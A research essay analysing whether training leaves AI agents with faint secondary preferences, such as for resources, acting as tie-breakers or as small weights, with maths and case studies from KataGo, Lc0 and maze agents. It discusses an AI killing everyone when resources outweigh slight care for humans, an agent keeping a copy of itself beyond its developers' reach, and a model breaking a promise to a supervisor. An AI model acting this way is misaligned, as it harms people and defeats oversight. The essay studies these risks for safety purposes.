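A commenter objected that caring slightly about something doesn't imply giving it a small share of resources. If saving Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI gives up a hundred billion stars, and it could do a great deal with them. By analogy, the commenter said, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples.

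Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant that an AI would put a billionth of its resources towards keeping humans alive, even after learning that it was extremely rich. He agreed that an AI could instead have a slight preference for human survival that the value of a galaxy would outweigh, but he wouldn't call that caring enough to spend a billionth of its resources. The commenter thought that setting aside a fixed share of resources made sense for people and for minds made up of several competing parts, but was a poor fit for typical agents trained by reinforcement learning.

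Another reader of Greenblatt's notes gave a numerical example. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. Killing eight billion people would then lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars. The reader thought such an AI would slow its expansion a little to keep people alive.

The AI spares humans only if doing so means giving up fewer than eight million stars, whatever fraction of the total that is. If it had to give up a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it would lose 100 trillion points to avoid losing eight billion, so it would kill everyone. If it could have a billion such galaxies and sparing humans meant giving up only a trillionth of their stars, that would still be 100 million stars, and it would still kill everyone.

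The two sides could therefore agree on the cost and on how much the AI cares in a small decision, and still reach opposite conclusions, because they make different assumptions about what happens as the AI gets richer. Those assumptions also determine what happens to a faint preference for resources.

| Assumption about a very rich agent | Slight care for humans | Faint preference for resources |
|---|---|---|
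| Linear main goal, fixed small weight on the other preference | fails if sparing them takes a fixed share of resources | gets nothing |
| Saturating main goal, fixed small weight on the other preference | succeeds, since the main goal hardly notices the cost | gets almost everything |
| Fixed share for each preference | succeeds if the share covers the cost | gets its share |

If an AI's main goal saturates, slight care for humans would be enough to save them, but a faint preference for resources could also take over. The two preferences can compete. For example, an agent whose main goal has levelled off might lose 0.001 of total value by killing everyone and gain one millionth from each unit of resources. If sparing humans takes a billionth of its resources, the agent spares them as long as it has fewer than a trillion units. Above that, its preference for resources outweighs its care for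 humans.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, one of them will probably be a want that more energy can always satisfy a little better. He argues that one such want is enough to make the AI try to capture all of the Sun's output. A preference for resources would be an obvious candidate, unless it levels off or is limited to a fixed share.

#### Could a faint preference get lost?

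Redwood Research's notes list some reasons a small motivation to save humans might fail even if the AI has ample resources to act on it. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a major loss. In an industrial race, AI systems that slow down for humans could lose a large part of what they would otherwise control. An AI might also never get round to something that mattered so little to it, as often happens with people and organisations.

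These reasons are weaker against a preference for resources. In a race, an agent that cares about humans falls behind because of it, while one that likes resources for their own sake may get ahead. Impatience reduces the value of resources that are useful only in the distant future, but not of resources the agent can enjoy now. Neglect could still matter if acquiring resources takes a separate project, but it matters less if the agent only has to keep a machine it is already using.

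The commenter with the peaches made a related point about agents that choose partly at random. Such an agent may occasionally pick its less preferred option in a single quick choice, but a long plan gives it many chances to change its mind. If it has a 1 percent chance of choosing extra resources at each step, and a plan to acquire them takes five such choices in a row, it completes the plan about once in ten billion attempts. It would therefore take small amounts of resources more often than it would complete long plans to acquire them.

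The most reassuring possibility is that an agent with a faint preference for resources takes a fixed share of what is available, but the amount it takes would still grow with the total. One millionth of 1,000 processors is too little to run anything, but one millionth of a billion is 1,000, which might be enough for the agent to keep a copy of itself running where its developers can't switch it off.

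## Which structure is training likely to produce?

Training is more likely to leave an agent with a small weight on resources than with an exact tie-breaker, though most of the evidence for this is indirect. The question is hard because training adjusts an agent according to the reward its actions earn. Agents with any of the three structures take free resources and usually leave alone those that would ruin the task. The structures can be told apart only by choices between these extremes, where the difference in reward is usually tiny.

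### How strongly does training correct a small weight?

Many developers train language models with a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use a simple version in which each possible answer has an adjustable number, its *logit*, and the model picks answers with probabilities proportional to e raised to their logits. How far a sampled answer's logit moves depends on its *advantage*:

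advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and training changes nothing. So if an agent grabs free processors in half of its answers and earns full reward in all of them, training does nothing about the grabbing. An agent with an exact tie-breaker never gives up expected reward for resources, so training on reward alone has no systematic way to remove the preference.

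A small weight lowers the reward, but perhaps only slightly. In the earlier example with a smooth peak, an agent with a weight ε of 0.01 loses ε²/2, or 0.00005. Training corrects such a small loss slowly. Suppose the agent chooses between grabbing and not grabbing with equal probability, and grabbing lowers the reward by L. With a learning rate of 1 and no division by the standard deviation, the average update lowers the logarithm of the odds of grabbing by L/2. If L is 0.1, about 20 updates at that speed lower it by 1, which cuts the odds by almost two thirds. If L is 0.00005, the same change takes 40,000 updates.

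Chance makes this worse when the reward is pass or fail. If two plans have success rates near 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.00005 between them at twice its standard error takes about 288 million runs of each. When training includes fewer runs, chance can easily push the preference for resources up instead of down.

Dividing by the standard deviation can strengthen the correction a lot. If four answers score 0.90000 and four score 0.89995, the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as for scores of 0.9 and 0.1. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which describes a language model trained to propose research ideas, uses a variant of GRPO without this division, to avoid a bias towards wordy answers. Without the division, the advantages would be only 0.000025 and −0.000025. So a choice that developers make for unrelated reasons can affect whether a small weight survives. Usually, though, the answers in a group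 also differ in ways that matter more for the reward. The standard deviation is then much larger, and the correction for a tiny loss is weak even with the division.

### Why rewards tend to produce weights

Developers often combine several aims by adding up points. If an agent gets 1 point for finishing a job and 0.001 for each dollar it leaves unspent, it learns to trade success against money at that rate. The scoring has no separate rule that makes money count only when two plans are equally likely to succeed.

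A weight can also appear when nobody chooses one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model* that gives each answer a single number. The usual formula for the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose raters comparing two equally long answers choose the one that is a quality point better 90 percent of the time. When two answers are equally good but one is 100 words longer, they choose the longer one 60 percent of the time. If the reward model adds a term for quality and a term for length, a quality point is worth ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and 100 extra words are worth ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. About 540 extra words then make up for one quality point. The raters may have used length only to decide between equally good answers, but a model trained on this reward can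 score higher by writing a worse answer at greater length.

Given enough comparisons between short strong answers and long weak ones, a flexible reward model could learn that length matters only when quality is equal. If the data contain few such comparisons, little prevents the model from treating length as a bonus everywhere.

Length bias is well documented. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three settings and found that rewards rose during training largely because answers got longer. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned length biases from the preference data. This shows that a secondary feature can become a large part of what training rewards, but it doesn't prove that the bias began as a tie-breaking habit, because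 longer answers are sometimes better.

Tendencies may also add up inside the agent. In Soubki and colleagues' simple version, each update raises or lowers an answer's logit, so the final logit is the sum of these changes. Large language models likewise build the score for each possible next word largely by adding contributions from many layers. If Turner is right that training on many tasks strengthens a general push towards power, that push could add to the task-specific reasons for a plan, and the agent would then behave as if it had a weight. This is only suggestive, because networks also contain parts that multiply signals or switch them off.

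### Choices with some randomness

Language models usually pick their words at random from a set of probabilities, so an agent built on one may choose differently when it faces the same situation twice. A common description of such choices is the *softmax* rule, in which the probability of a plan is proportional to

e^((G + εR)/T)

T is the *temperature*. When it is close to zero, the agent almost always picks the plan with the highest total, and when it is high, the choice is close to random.

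Suppose T is 0.001 and a rival plan's extra resources add 0.0005 to its total through R. The table shows how often the agent picks the rival plan over the default.

| Rival's loss in G | Picks rival without R | Picks rival with R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.001 | 27% | 38% |
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 1.1% |

R multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, in every row, but it changes the probability by 12 percentage points at an exact tie and by less than half a point when the loss is 0.005. Based on these choices, an observer could easily mistake the agent for one that uses a tie-breaker with a slightly blurred tolerance. But if the rival plan offers 20 times the resources, an agent with this weight chooses it 99 percent of the time, even with the loss of 0.005. An agent with a true near-tie rule and a tolerance below 0.005 would still reject the plan.

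A common training method produces a rule of this kind. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts too far from an earlier version of itself. If the penalty is β times a standard measure of the difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best possible trained model chooses each plan with probability proportional to

(old probability) × e^(reward/β)

Training therefore preserves the old model's preferences and adds the reward to them on a logarithmic scale. EvoIdeator used a β of 0.01. Suppose the old model was twice as likely to choose a plan with 100 extra processor-hours as one without them. At that β, if the two plans earn equal reward, the trained model still prefers the extra hours two to one. If the extra hours lower the reward by 0.001, it chooses them 64 percent of the time, and if they lower it by 0.05, only 1.3 percent of the time. The preference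 reverses when the loss of reward exceeds 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007.

If the old model's odds double with every additional 100 processor-hours, the trained model has a constant weight of about 0.00007 per processor-hour. This can happen without anyone rewarding resources, because the preference can come from what the model learned earlier. The calculation assumes that training runs until it reaches the best possible model. A shorter run would typically leave more of the old preference.

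### How could training produce a tie-breaker?

The best argument for tie-breaking starts from the uneven correction described above. Training quickly suppresses resource grabs that lower the reward by 0.1 and hardly affects those that lower it by 0.00005. If the agent can tell these situations apart, it may learn to act on R only where doing so barely lowers the reward.

A network can control how strongly the preference for resources affects its choices with a *gate*, a signal that multiplies another signal. The preference has almost no effect when the gate is near zero and almost its full effect when the gate is near one. Training could open the gate when plans look almost equal on G and close it otherwise, which would produce a near-tie rule with a gradual cutoff. How large a gap still counted as a near-tie would depend on which losses training had time to correct. With the learning speed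 used earlier, 10,000 updates would noticeably suppress resource grabs that lower the reward by more than about 0.0002.

This works only if the network handles ties separately from other choices. If one shared component pushes towards resources everywhere, correcting the agent for sacrificing other goals to get resources also weakens the preference at ties, and the agent ends up with a smaller weight instead of a gate. Even a well-trained gate may fail outside training. An agent that never saw an offer above 100 processor-hours hasn't learned whether the gate should stay closed when someone offers a million.

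#### Does gradient descent break ties itself?

Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. When many settings fit the data equally well, it can break the tie by ending up at the one whose parameters are smallest overall. But this tie-breaking in training can give the agent a small weight on resources rather than a preference for them that only breaks ties.

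Suppose an agent scores plans as aG + bR, with a and b both starting at zero. In training, every plan that adds one unit of G also adds half a unit of R, and the correct score for the pair is 1. Any setting with a + 0.5b = 1 fits the data perfectly, including a = 1 and b = 0, which ignores R. But each training step changes a by twice as much as b, because the data contain G and R in that proportion. Gradient descent therefore stops at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, where the sum of squares is 0.8, compared with 1 for the setting that ignores R. The trained agent will give up to half a unit of G for one unit of R, although valuing G alone would have fit the training data equally well.

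Soudry and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a straight boundary can separate two classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic error slowly turns towards the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary also needs the smallest parameters to put every example at a given distance on the correct side. Lyu and Li (2020) proved that, for a class of deep networks, gradient descent converges to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the widest margin but may not achieve it. Razin and Cohen (2020) found cases in which no norm, or measure of size, explains the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. So the rule of the smallest parameters is a good guide to simple models but is less reliable for large networks.

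More varied data can remove the accidental weight. If the agent also sees plans that add one unit of G and no R, and these should also be worth 1, only a = 1 and b = 0 fits the data perfectly. But training on real tasks may rarely separate G from R this cleanly, since agents with more resources often do better work.

### Training a tie-breaker on purpose

Skalse and colleagues needed special methods to train agents that rank one reward strictly above another. Their first method applies a tolerance at every step and needs a separate estimate of future reward for each goal. With this method, an agent that learns from experience must also assume that it will keep following the same procedure. Ordinary training gives an agent one combined reward, so it doesn't supply the separate estimates.

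Their second method adjusts the agent's policy directly and learns the two goals at different speeds. It first improves G, then improves R much more slowly while trying to keep G within a shrinking tolerance of the level it reached. A multiplier λ rises whenever G falls too low. With learning rates β₁ for G and β₂ for R, each update combines the two goals as

(β₁ + λβ₂) × (direction that improves G) + β₂ × (direction that improves R)

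This is a weighted sum whose weights change during training. The proof requires β₂/β₁ to approach zero. For example, β₁ and β₂ might be t^(−0.6) and t^(−0.9) at update t, with the rate for λ in between. The weight on R is then at most 0.016 times the weight on G after a million updates, and at most 0.001 times after ten billion. In effect, the method approaches the infinitesimal weight that reproduces exact tie-breaking in linear problems.

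An ordinary training run has no such schedule, so it is unlikely to produce strict priority in this way by accident. Skalse and colleagues also guarantee only what the agent eventually learns, not how it behaves while learning. For the first method, the guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often.

#### A "lexicographic" reward that isn't

Developers may also call a reward lexicographic when its arithmetic is not. In *EvoIdeator*, a language model judges each research proposal against nine yes-or-no items. Five are primary, such as feasibility and sound method, and four are secondary, such as writing and length. If a proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets.

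The last column of the table shows a simple reward that would give primary items strict priority.

| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward in EvoIdeator | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |

A proposal that meets three primary items and all the secondary ones earns 7, more than a proposal that meets every item. If it also meets a fourth primary item, its reward drops to 4. When two proposals meet all five primary items, secondary items don't count toward the reward, so they can't break the tie. The formula therefore doesn't give primary items strict priority when a proposal meets few of them, and doesn't use secondary items to break ties when it meets most of them.

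The developers wanted to give the model more guidance early in training and then concentrate on the primary items. The model still improved on those items: with a different judge in testing, its revised proposals met about 3.2 of the five on average, compared with 2.7 for the original model. Its first drafts met only about 1.5. If the training judge was similarly strict, most of them were scored by the plain sum of nine items. A good result therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned the priority its developers intended.

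The weight of 5 in the last column works because the secondary items can add at most 4 points, but resources have no such natural limit.

### Preferences that spread without direct reward

Even if no reward mentions resources, training can strengthen a preference for them because it tends to occur together with good work. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. They describe it with an equation that the geneticist George Price developed for natural selection. Let s measure how much of a trait an answer shows, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If each answer's trait score stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

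Cov(ω, s)

The change in a trait's share of answers equals the covariance between having the trait and the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. It is positive when training boosts answers that have the trait. Suppose an agent reserves extra processors in 20 percent of its answers, and an update makes those answers 1.1 times as likely on average because they also tend to contain better plans. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the share rises to 22 percent, even if the extra processors didn't help with anything.

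To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right only 10 or 25 percent of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect at the end. This makes sense if each question had four options, as their sample question did, because a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess.

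The model's habit of following hints grew strong enough to override correct answers. A tie-breaker would do that only if the model had no better answer of its own. That may have been true here, since the model had only half a billion parameters and perhaps couldn't solve many of the questions. Similarly, if reserving extra processors predicts success well enough, an agent may come to rely on it and stop checking whether the task needs them.

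Another experiment tracked 15 internal features of a somewhat larger model as it trained on word problems. Features generally became more active if they were initially correlated with high reward and less active if with low reward. Most of the change came within the first five training steps. A preference for resources could therefore grow inside a network before it has much effect on what the agent does.

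Soubki and colleagues stress that the equation accounts for changes after the fact and doesn't forecast them. It also can't distinguish a weight from a tie-breaker, because it counts how often a trait appears, not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents another framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use such methods to study whether resource-gathering spreads mainly through tasks where it helps or through tasks where it is merely harmless. If it spreads mainly where it helps, the agent has little reason to learn that resources matter only when its options are otherwise tied.

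The variety of training may matter too. In a toy mathematical model, *Physics of RL* compares agents that reason about how to get reward with agents that learn what works without thinking about reward. More varied training makes the reward-seeking kind more likely to win, because the same reasoning works in every task. With enough variety, that kind can win even if such reasoning is very rare at first. Varied training could favor a habit of gathering resources in the same way, since money and computing power help with many tasks.

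### Does a secondary preference grow during training?

The closest evidence from a leading model concerns the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of the model from each stage on invented documents. For example, one copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, while the other copy's documents swapped those preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes its grader prefers, the grader's preference affects the model's behavior more than the users' preference does.

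The difference grew over the training run, but it stayed small and changed little when the documents set users against the company's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law. Most of these choices were between styles that work equally well, such as single and double quotation marks, so a preference that only breaks ties could explain them.

A test of honesty is harder to explain that way. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. Late in training, it broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. If it had read that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. Earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling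 Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually left its task unfinished, even though it had read that the company's leadership wanted the task done. A preference ranked strictly below finishing the task couldn't have this effect, so the grader's approval must have had a lot of weight, or even been the model's main goal. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions lowered the rate of broken promises at the early stage.

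Højmark and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds. This suits a softmax agent because a fixed weight changes the log-odds by the same amount whether an action is common or rare. By this measure, the gap in the promise test grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Under the softmax rule, the gap is proportional to the grader's weight minus the weight of the opposing authority, divided by the temperature. A lower temperature, which makes the model more decisive, could therefore also have widened the gap, but it would have had to fall to less than a fifth of its earlier value to explain the whole change.

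They also explain why such a preference is hard to train away. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that cares about the grader and one that cares about the developers' aims act alike and earn the same reward. More varied training may not help, because a model that predicts its grader well can score highly in the new situations too. A preference for resources is easier to correct in one respect, because developers can include tasks where extra resources visibly harm the result.

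Growth of this kind isn't inevitable. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the forum writer vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the result for o3. But it means developers can't assume a secondary preference will grow or stay faint without checking several stages of their own training run.

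## What have game-playing and simulated agents with a secondary reward done?

Researchers have to infer the structure of a language model's faint preference from the model's choices. In some game programs, engineers added a secondary aim themselves, so anyone can look up the formula. In other experiments, training rewarded a secondary aim alongside the main one, or instilled one by accident. None of these agents handles money or servers, and most are tiny by today's standards, but their secondary aims combine with a main goal in the same ways, as a tie-breaker or a small weight.

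### KataGo and the size of a win

In the board game Go, the player with more points wins, by any margin. A program trained only to win gets the same reward for a half-point win as for a 20-point one, and such programs often give points away once they are safely ahead. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added a secondary reward for the margin to the open-source program KataGo, to make it more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap.

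A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. To this KataGo adds a score term:

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin in points, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of each search. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. Because the arctangent levels off, the term stays between −c and c.

This is a weighted trade-off with a ceiling on R. A certain win and a certain loss differ by 2, so one percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. On a full-sized 19×19 board, a weight of 0.4 gives the following exchange rates for a certain gain over the predicted margin.

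| Points gained | Largest acceptable drop in the chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 10 | 6.2 percentage points |
| 50 | 15.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 18.8 percentage points |

The network actually predicts a spread of margins, which flattens the curve and makes a small gain worth somewhat less. Even so, the score term is too large to count as a faint preference. Its range is 0.8 and the win term's is 2, a ratio of 0.4. The ratio for the research agent with a weight of 0.000005 is one eighteenth. KataGo still plays at a superhuman level, probably because its two aims seldom conflict. A move that gains points usually helps it win as well. Once a game is practically decided, the chance of winning hardly differs between reasonable moves, so the score term determines the choice much as a tie-breaker would.

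Because x₀ moves, the ceiling limits what KataGo can give up in one search, but not what it can give up over several. Gaining 50 points in one search is worth at most 15.4 percentage points. If KataGo gained them in five searches, ten at a time, and the prediction caught up after each one, it could give up 6.2 percentage points each time, or 31 in total. This is a milder form of the problem with a tolerance that resets at every step. Such series of trades are rare in Go, but an agent that collects resources over months might find many of them.

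*gtp_example.cfg*, a sample settings file for KataGo, gives winning a factor of 1.0 and splits the score term into a static part with a factor of 0.10 and a dynamic part with a factor of 0.30. It also moves the centre of the dynamic part a fifth of the way towards an even score, which should reduce the resetting a little.

The same file has an optional penalty for repeating moves from earlier games, so that KataGo varies its play. According to the comments in the file, even a penalty of 0.001 makes a difference, and values that are too large may lead to bad play. A penalty of 0.001 is equivalent to a twentieth of a percentage point of winning chance. Many moves in the opening of a Go game are almost equally good, so a preference this small can decide which one the program plays.

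#### Does the score term ever lose games?

Wu doesn't report a test with the score term switched off. The nearest evidence is in *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), which compared KataGo with a solver that plays certain endgames perfectly. Starting from theoretically won positions, KataGo kept the win in 90.8 percent of matches in one test set and in all matches in another.

Husna and Müller also looked at 125 positions with a single best type of move, judged by how much it improves the position. With a short search, KataGo found a winning move 97.6 percent of the time but the best type of move only 85 percent. They conclude that it seems to look for any win. These positions can't show that the score term has little influence, because they come from problems in which White wins by exactly half a point if both sides play perfectly. Every winning move therefore leads to the same margin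 against a perfect opponent, so the score term doesn't favor one over another.

KataGo also often preferred a simple capture to a slightly more valuable move. Husna and Müller attribute this to the network not having learned the relative values of those moves. That is more plausible than a preference for captured stones, since the formula contains no reward for captures. An observer could therefore mistake an error about G for a preference for something else.

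### Leela Chess Zero and the length of a game

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess program that tended to shuffle its pieces in won positions instead of finishing the game. Version 0.25 (Lc0, 2020) added a network output that predicts how many moves are left, partly so that the search could choose a faster win.

Lc0 evaluates a position with a number Q between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the length of the game counts only when Q is above 0.80, where the program favors shorter wins, or below −0.80, where it favors longer losses. The bonus for game length is at most 0.03. If a draw counts as half a win, a Q of 0.80 means an expected score of 90 percent, and 0.03 equals 1.5 percentage points.

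Below this cap, the bonus is proportional to the number of moves saved. The documentation prints the rate to two decimals as 0.00, so it could be any value below 0.005. For a final of the TCEC computer-chess championship, Lc0 used a rate of 0.0027 per move and the same threshold of 0.8. At that rate, the bonus reaches its cap when a move shortens the game by about 11 moves. The program then multiplies the bonus by 1.65|Q| − 0.65Q², which is about 0.90 at the threshold and 1 for a certain win.

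Lc0's bonus for shorter games depends on how good the position is, not on how close two moves are in value, so it is neither a tie-breaker nor a plain weight. In a balanced position, Lc0 ignores game length even when two moves have exactly equal Q. In a position with a Q of 0.95, it can choose a move that is 0.02 worse if that move shortens the game by 12 moves, because the bonus is then about 0.029.

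An equivalent research agent would ignore spare processors until its experiment was 90 percent likely to succeed, and then give up as much as 1.5 percentage points of that chance to get some. Like an exact tie-breaker, this preference would not show up in tests on hard, unfinished experiments. But the threshold also protects the main goal, because if the agent gave up a little of its chance of success at each of many steps, the bonus would switch off once that chance fell to 90 percent.

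In the TalkChess thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson wrote that the feature doesn't appear to make Lc0 stronger but does tend to reduce the "trolling" it was known for. This is one user's impression, but I would expect the same from a preference that has a low cap and acts only in nearly decided games.

### Keys that open nothing

Engineers chose the secondary aims of KataGo and Lc0, but an agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) acquired one that nobody intended. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest takes one key, so keys are useful only for opening them.

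Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so a key was almost always worth having. They then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Collecting extra keys usually only delayed the agent's reward, because it could still open the remaining chests afterwards. But its training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 50 steps lowers the value of a chest by about 5 percent. The game also displays the keys the agent already holds in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those pictures, leaving chests unopened. That looks more like a failure of perception than a choice to give up chests for keys.

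It is hard to tell from this result whether the agent's preference for keys is a tie-breaker, a tolerance or a weight. If G is the discounted reward, exact tie-breaking is ruled out, because the agent accepted a delay to collect keys it couldn't use. If G is the number of chests opened, delays don't matter and a tie-breaker would explain most of the behaviour. A tolerance or a weight would explain it on either definition. The experiment couldn't distinguish them because it didn't vary how much reward the agent had to give up for each key. Keys may not even be secondary, since Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

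#### How much contrary experience does it take?

An obvious remedy is to include some mazes with more keys than chests in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game to find out how many such mazes are needed. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. They replaced a share of these, from none to all, with mazes that had 10 keys and 3 chests.

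With standard training, the agent kept putting keys ahead of chests until about 10 percent of the mazes were contrary. In a simpler game, where a mouse had to learn to look for cheese rather than the dish that usually held it, 1 percent was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 percent greatly reduced a similar error in a coin-collecting game.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also explain why a small share of contrary mazes can fail to remove the habit. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the mazes are contrary, an agent that does badly only in those loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average may leave the habit in place whenever α is no larger than ε. (This ε measures how imperfect the training is, not the weight on resources.) For example, if one maze in a thousand is contrary and the agent loses half its reward there, its average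 falls by only 0.0005, and training corrects such a small loss slowly.

Their alternative is to train on the mazes where the agent has the highest *regret*, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in contrary mazes, so the method selects more of them. When a program calculated the best possible reward exactly, the most flexible version of this method prevented the habit even if only one maze in 100,000 was initially contrary. When the method had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own past results, the same version did worse than standard training in the keys game. Chests are rare in the contrary mazes, so the agent seldom got a good result there, and the method underestimated its regret.

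The method could detect an agent that gives up task success for resources, as long as developers know how well the task could have gone. An agent that favors resources only to break exact ties has zero regret, however many useless keys it carries, so the method can't detect it.

### Small rewards that took over

Designers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, and these can backfire. In one case from the 1990s, an agent riding a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for riding towards a target and lost nothing for riding away.

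A small weight can have such a large effect because there is no limit to the progress the bicycle can collect. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reaching the target earns 1 point and ends the ride, while each metre of progress earns 0.001. If the bicycle rides in a circle 100 metres across, far from the target, it gets about 100 metres closer on one half of the lap and moves away on the other half, so each lap earns 0.1. With little discounting, circling beats any direct ride after a dozen laps or so. Subtracting 0.001 for every metre ridden away from the target would fix this, because a full circle would then earn nothing.

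#### A bonus for exploring

Exploration bonuses show the same problem on a larger scale. In some games, an agent that tries random actions almost never finds a reward. Researchers therefore give it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and train it on the sum

task reward + λ × bonus

where λ is a fixed weight. They usually call the bonus an "intrinsic reward", because the agent generates it itself.

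*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a small maze. An agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at a goal at the top. Red dots in a corridor at the bottom appear in new places every episode, so they never become familiar and keep producing bonuses. The agent with a fixed bonus was distracted by the dots and earned less task reward than an agent trained without a bonus.

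In 61 Atari video games, the fixed bonus helped about as often as it hurt. Chen and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.49 (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52) that a run with the bonus would beat a run on task reward alone. They used the single weight λ that worked best across the games. They also tried several weights in a smaller set of games, and none was consistently good. A bonus about as large as the task reward improved results in *James Bond* but worsened them in *Yars' Revenge*.

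Their own method puts the task strictly first. It asks for the highest combined reward among policies that earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows that best reward in advance, so the method trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The agent then maximises

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

where α rises when the bonus-seeking policy earns less task reward than its companion and falls when it earns more. The probability of beating task reward alone rose to 0.65, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.67. In the games where the fixed bonus had helped, the new method did at least as well on average, though the intervals overlapped widely.

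The constraint describes a form of exact tie-breaking, but the agent uses a weight that keeps changing. No constant weight reproduced its results in the games where Chen and colleagues compared them. The agent also beat a version that reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59. With a different type of bonus, its advantage was less consistent, so the method may need tuning to the secondary reward.

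These agents' designers want the bonus to influence behaviour, because the agent has to explore to find the task reward. They also monitor task reward throughout training and reduce the bonus when it does harm. When an agent acquires a faint preference for resources by accident, nobody wants it to influence behaviour and nobody is adjusting α.

### When the main goal is out of reach

α fell early in the red-dot maze, before the agent had found the goal. This makes sense because when every known policy earns zero task reward, the policies tie and the bonus decides between them, even if the task has strict priority. That is useful for exploration, but if the secondary reward were for resources, the agent would collect them for as long as it couldn't work out how to do its task.

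Skalse and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their algorithms for strict priorities, running each one ten times in each of three simulated environments. The first priority was to keep a measure of unsafe behavior low, and the second was to earn task reward.

In one environment, an agent has to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart inside a safe region. All the lexicographic agents learned fairly safe behaviour. The version that applies a tolerance to each action earned the most reward of the safer algorithms, while the two versions that adjust the whole policy were safer still but earned less.

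In a grid with unsafe squares, the order was reversed. The agent earns reward for reaching a goal region quickly, but at each step it has a 10 percent chance of moving in a random direction. The version with a tolerance on each action was the safest of all the algorithms but earned no reward. Every route to the goal may have carried some risk of slipping onto an unsafe square, which an agent that puts safety strictly first would not accept for any reward. Or the agent may have failed to learn a route. The two policy-adjusting versions were less safe but earned the most reward. All three versions ranked the goals the same way, so the ranking alone doesn't predict what a trained agent will do.

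In the last environment, a car had to cross a busy intersection, with a penalty of 1 for each collision and a reward of 10 for arriving. None of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions. They collided about as often as an agent acting at random, though they did get better at reaching the destination. One of the lexicographic agents, although designed to put safety strictly first, behaved like ordinary agents trained without a safety goal and earned roughly as much reward.

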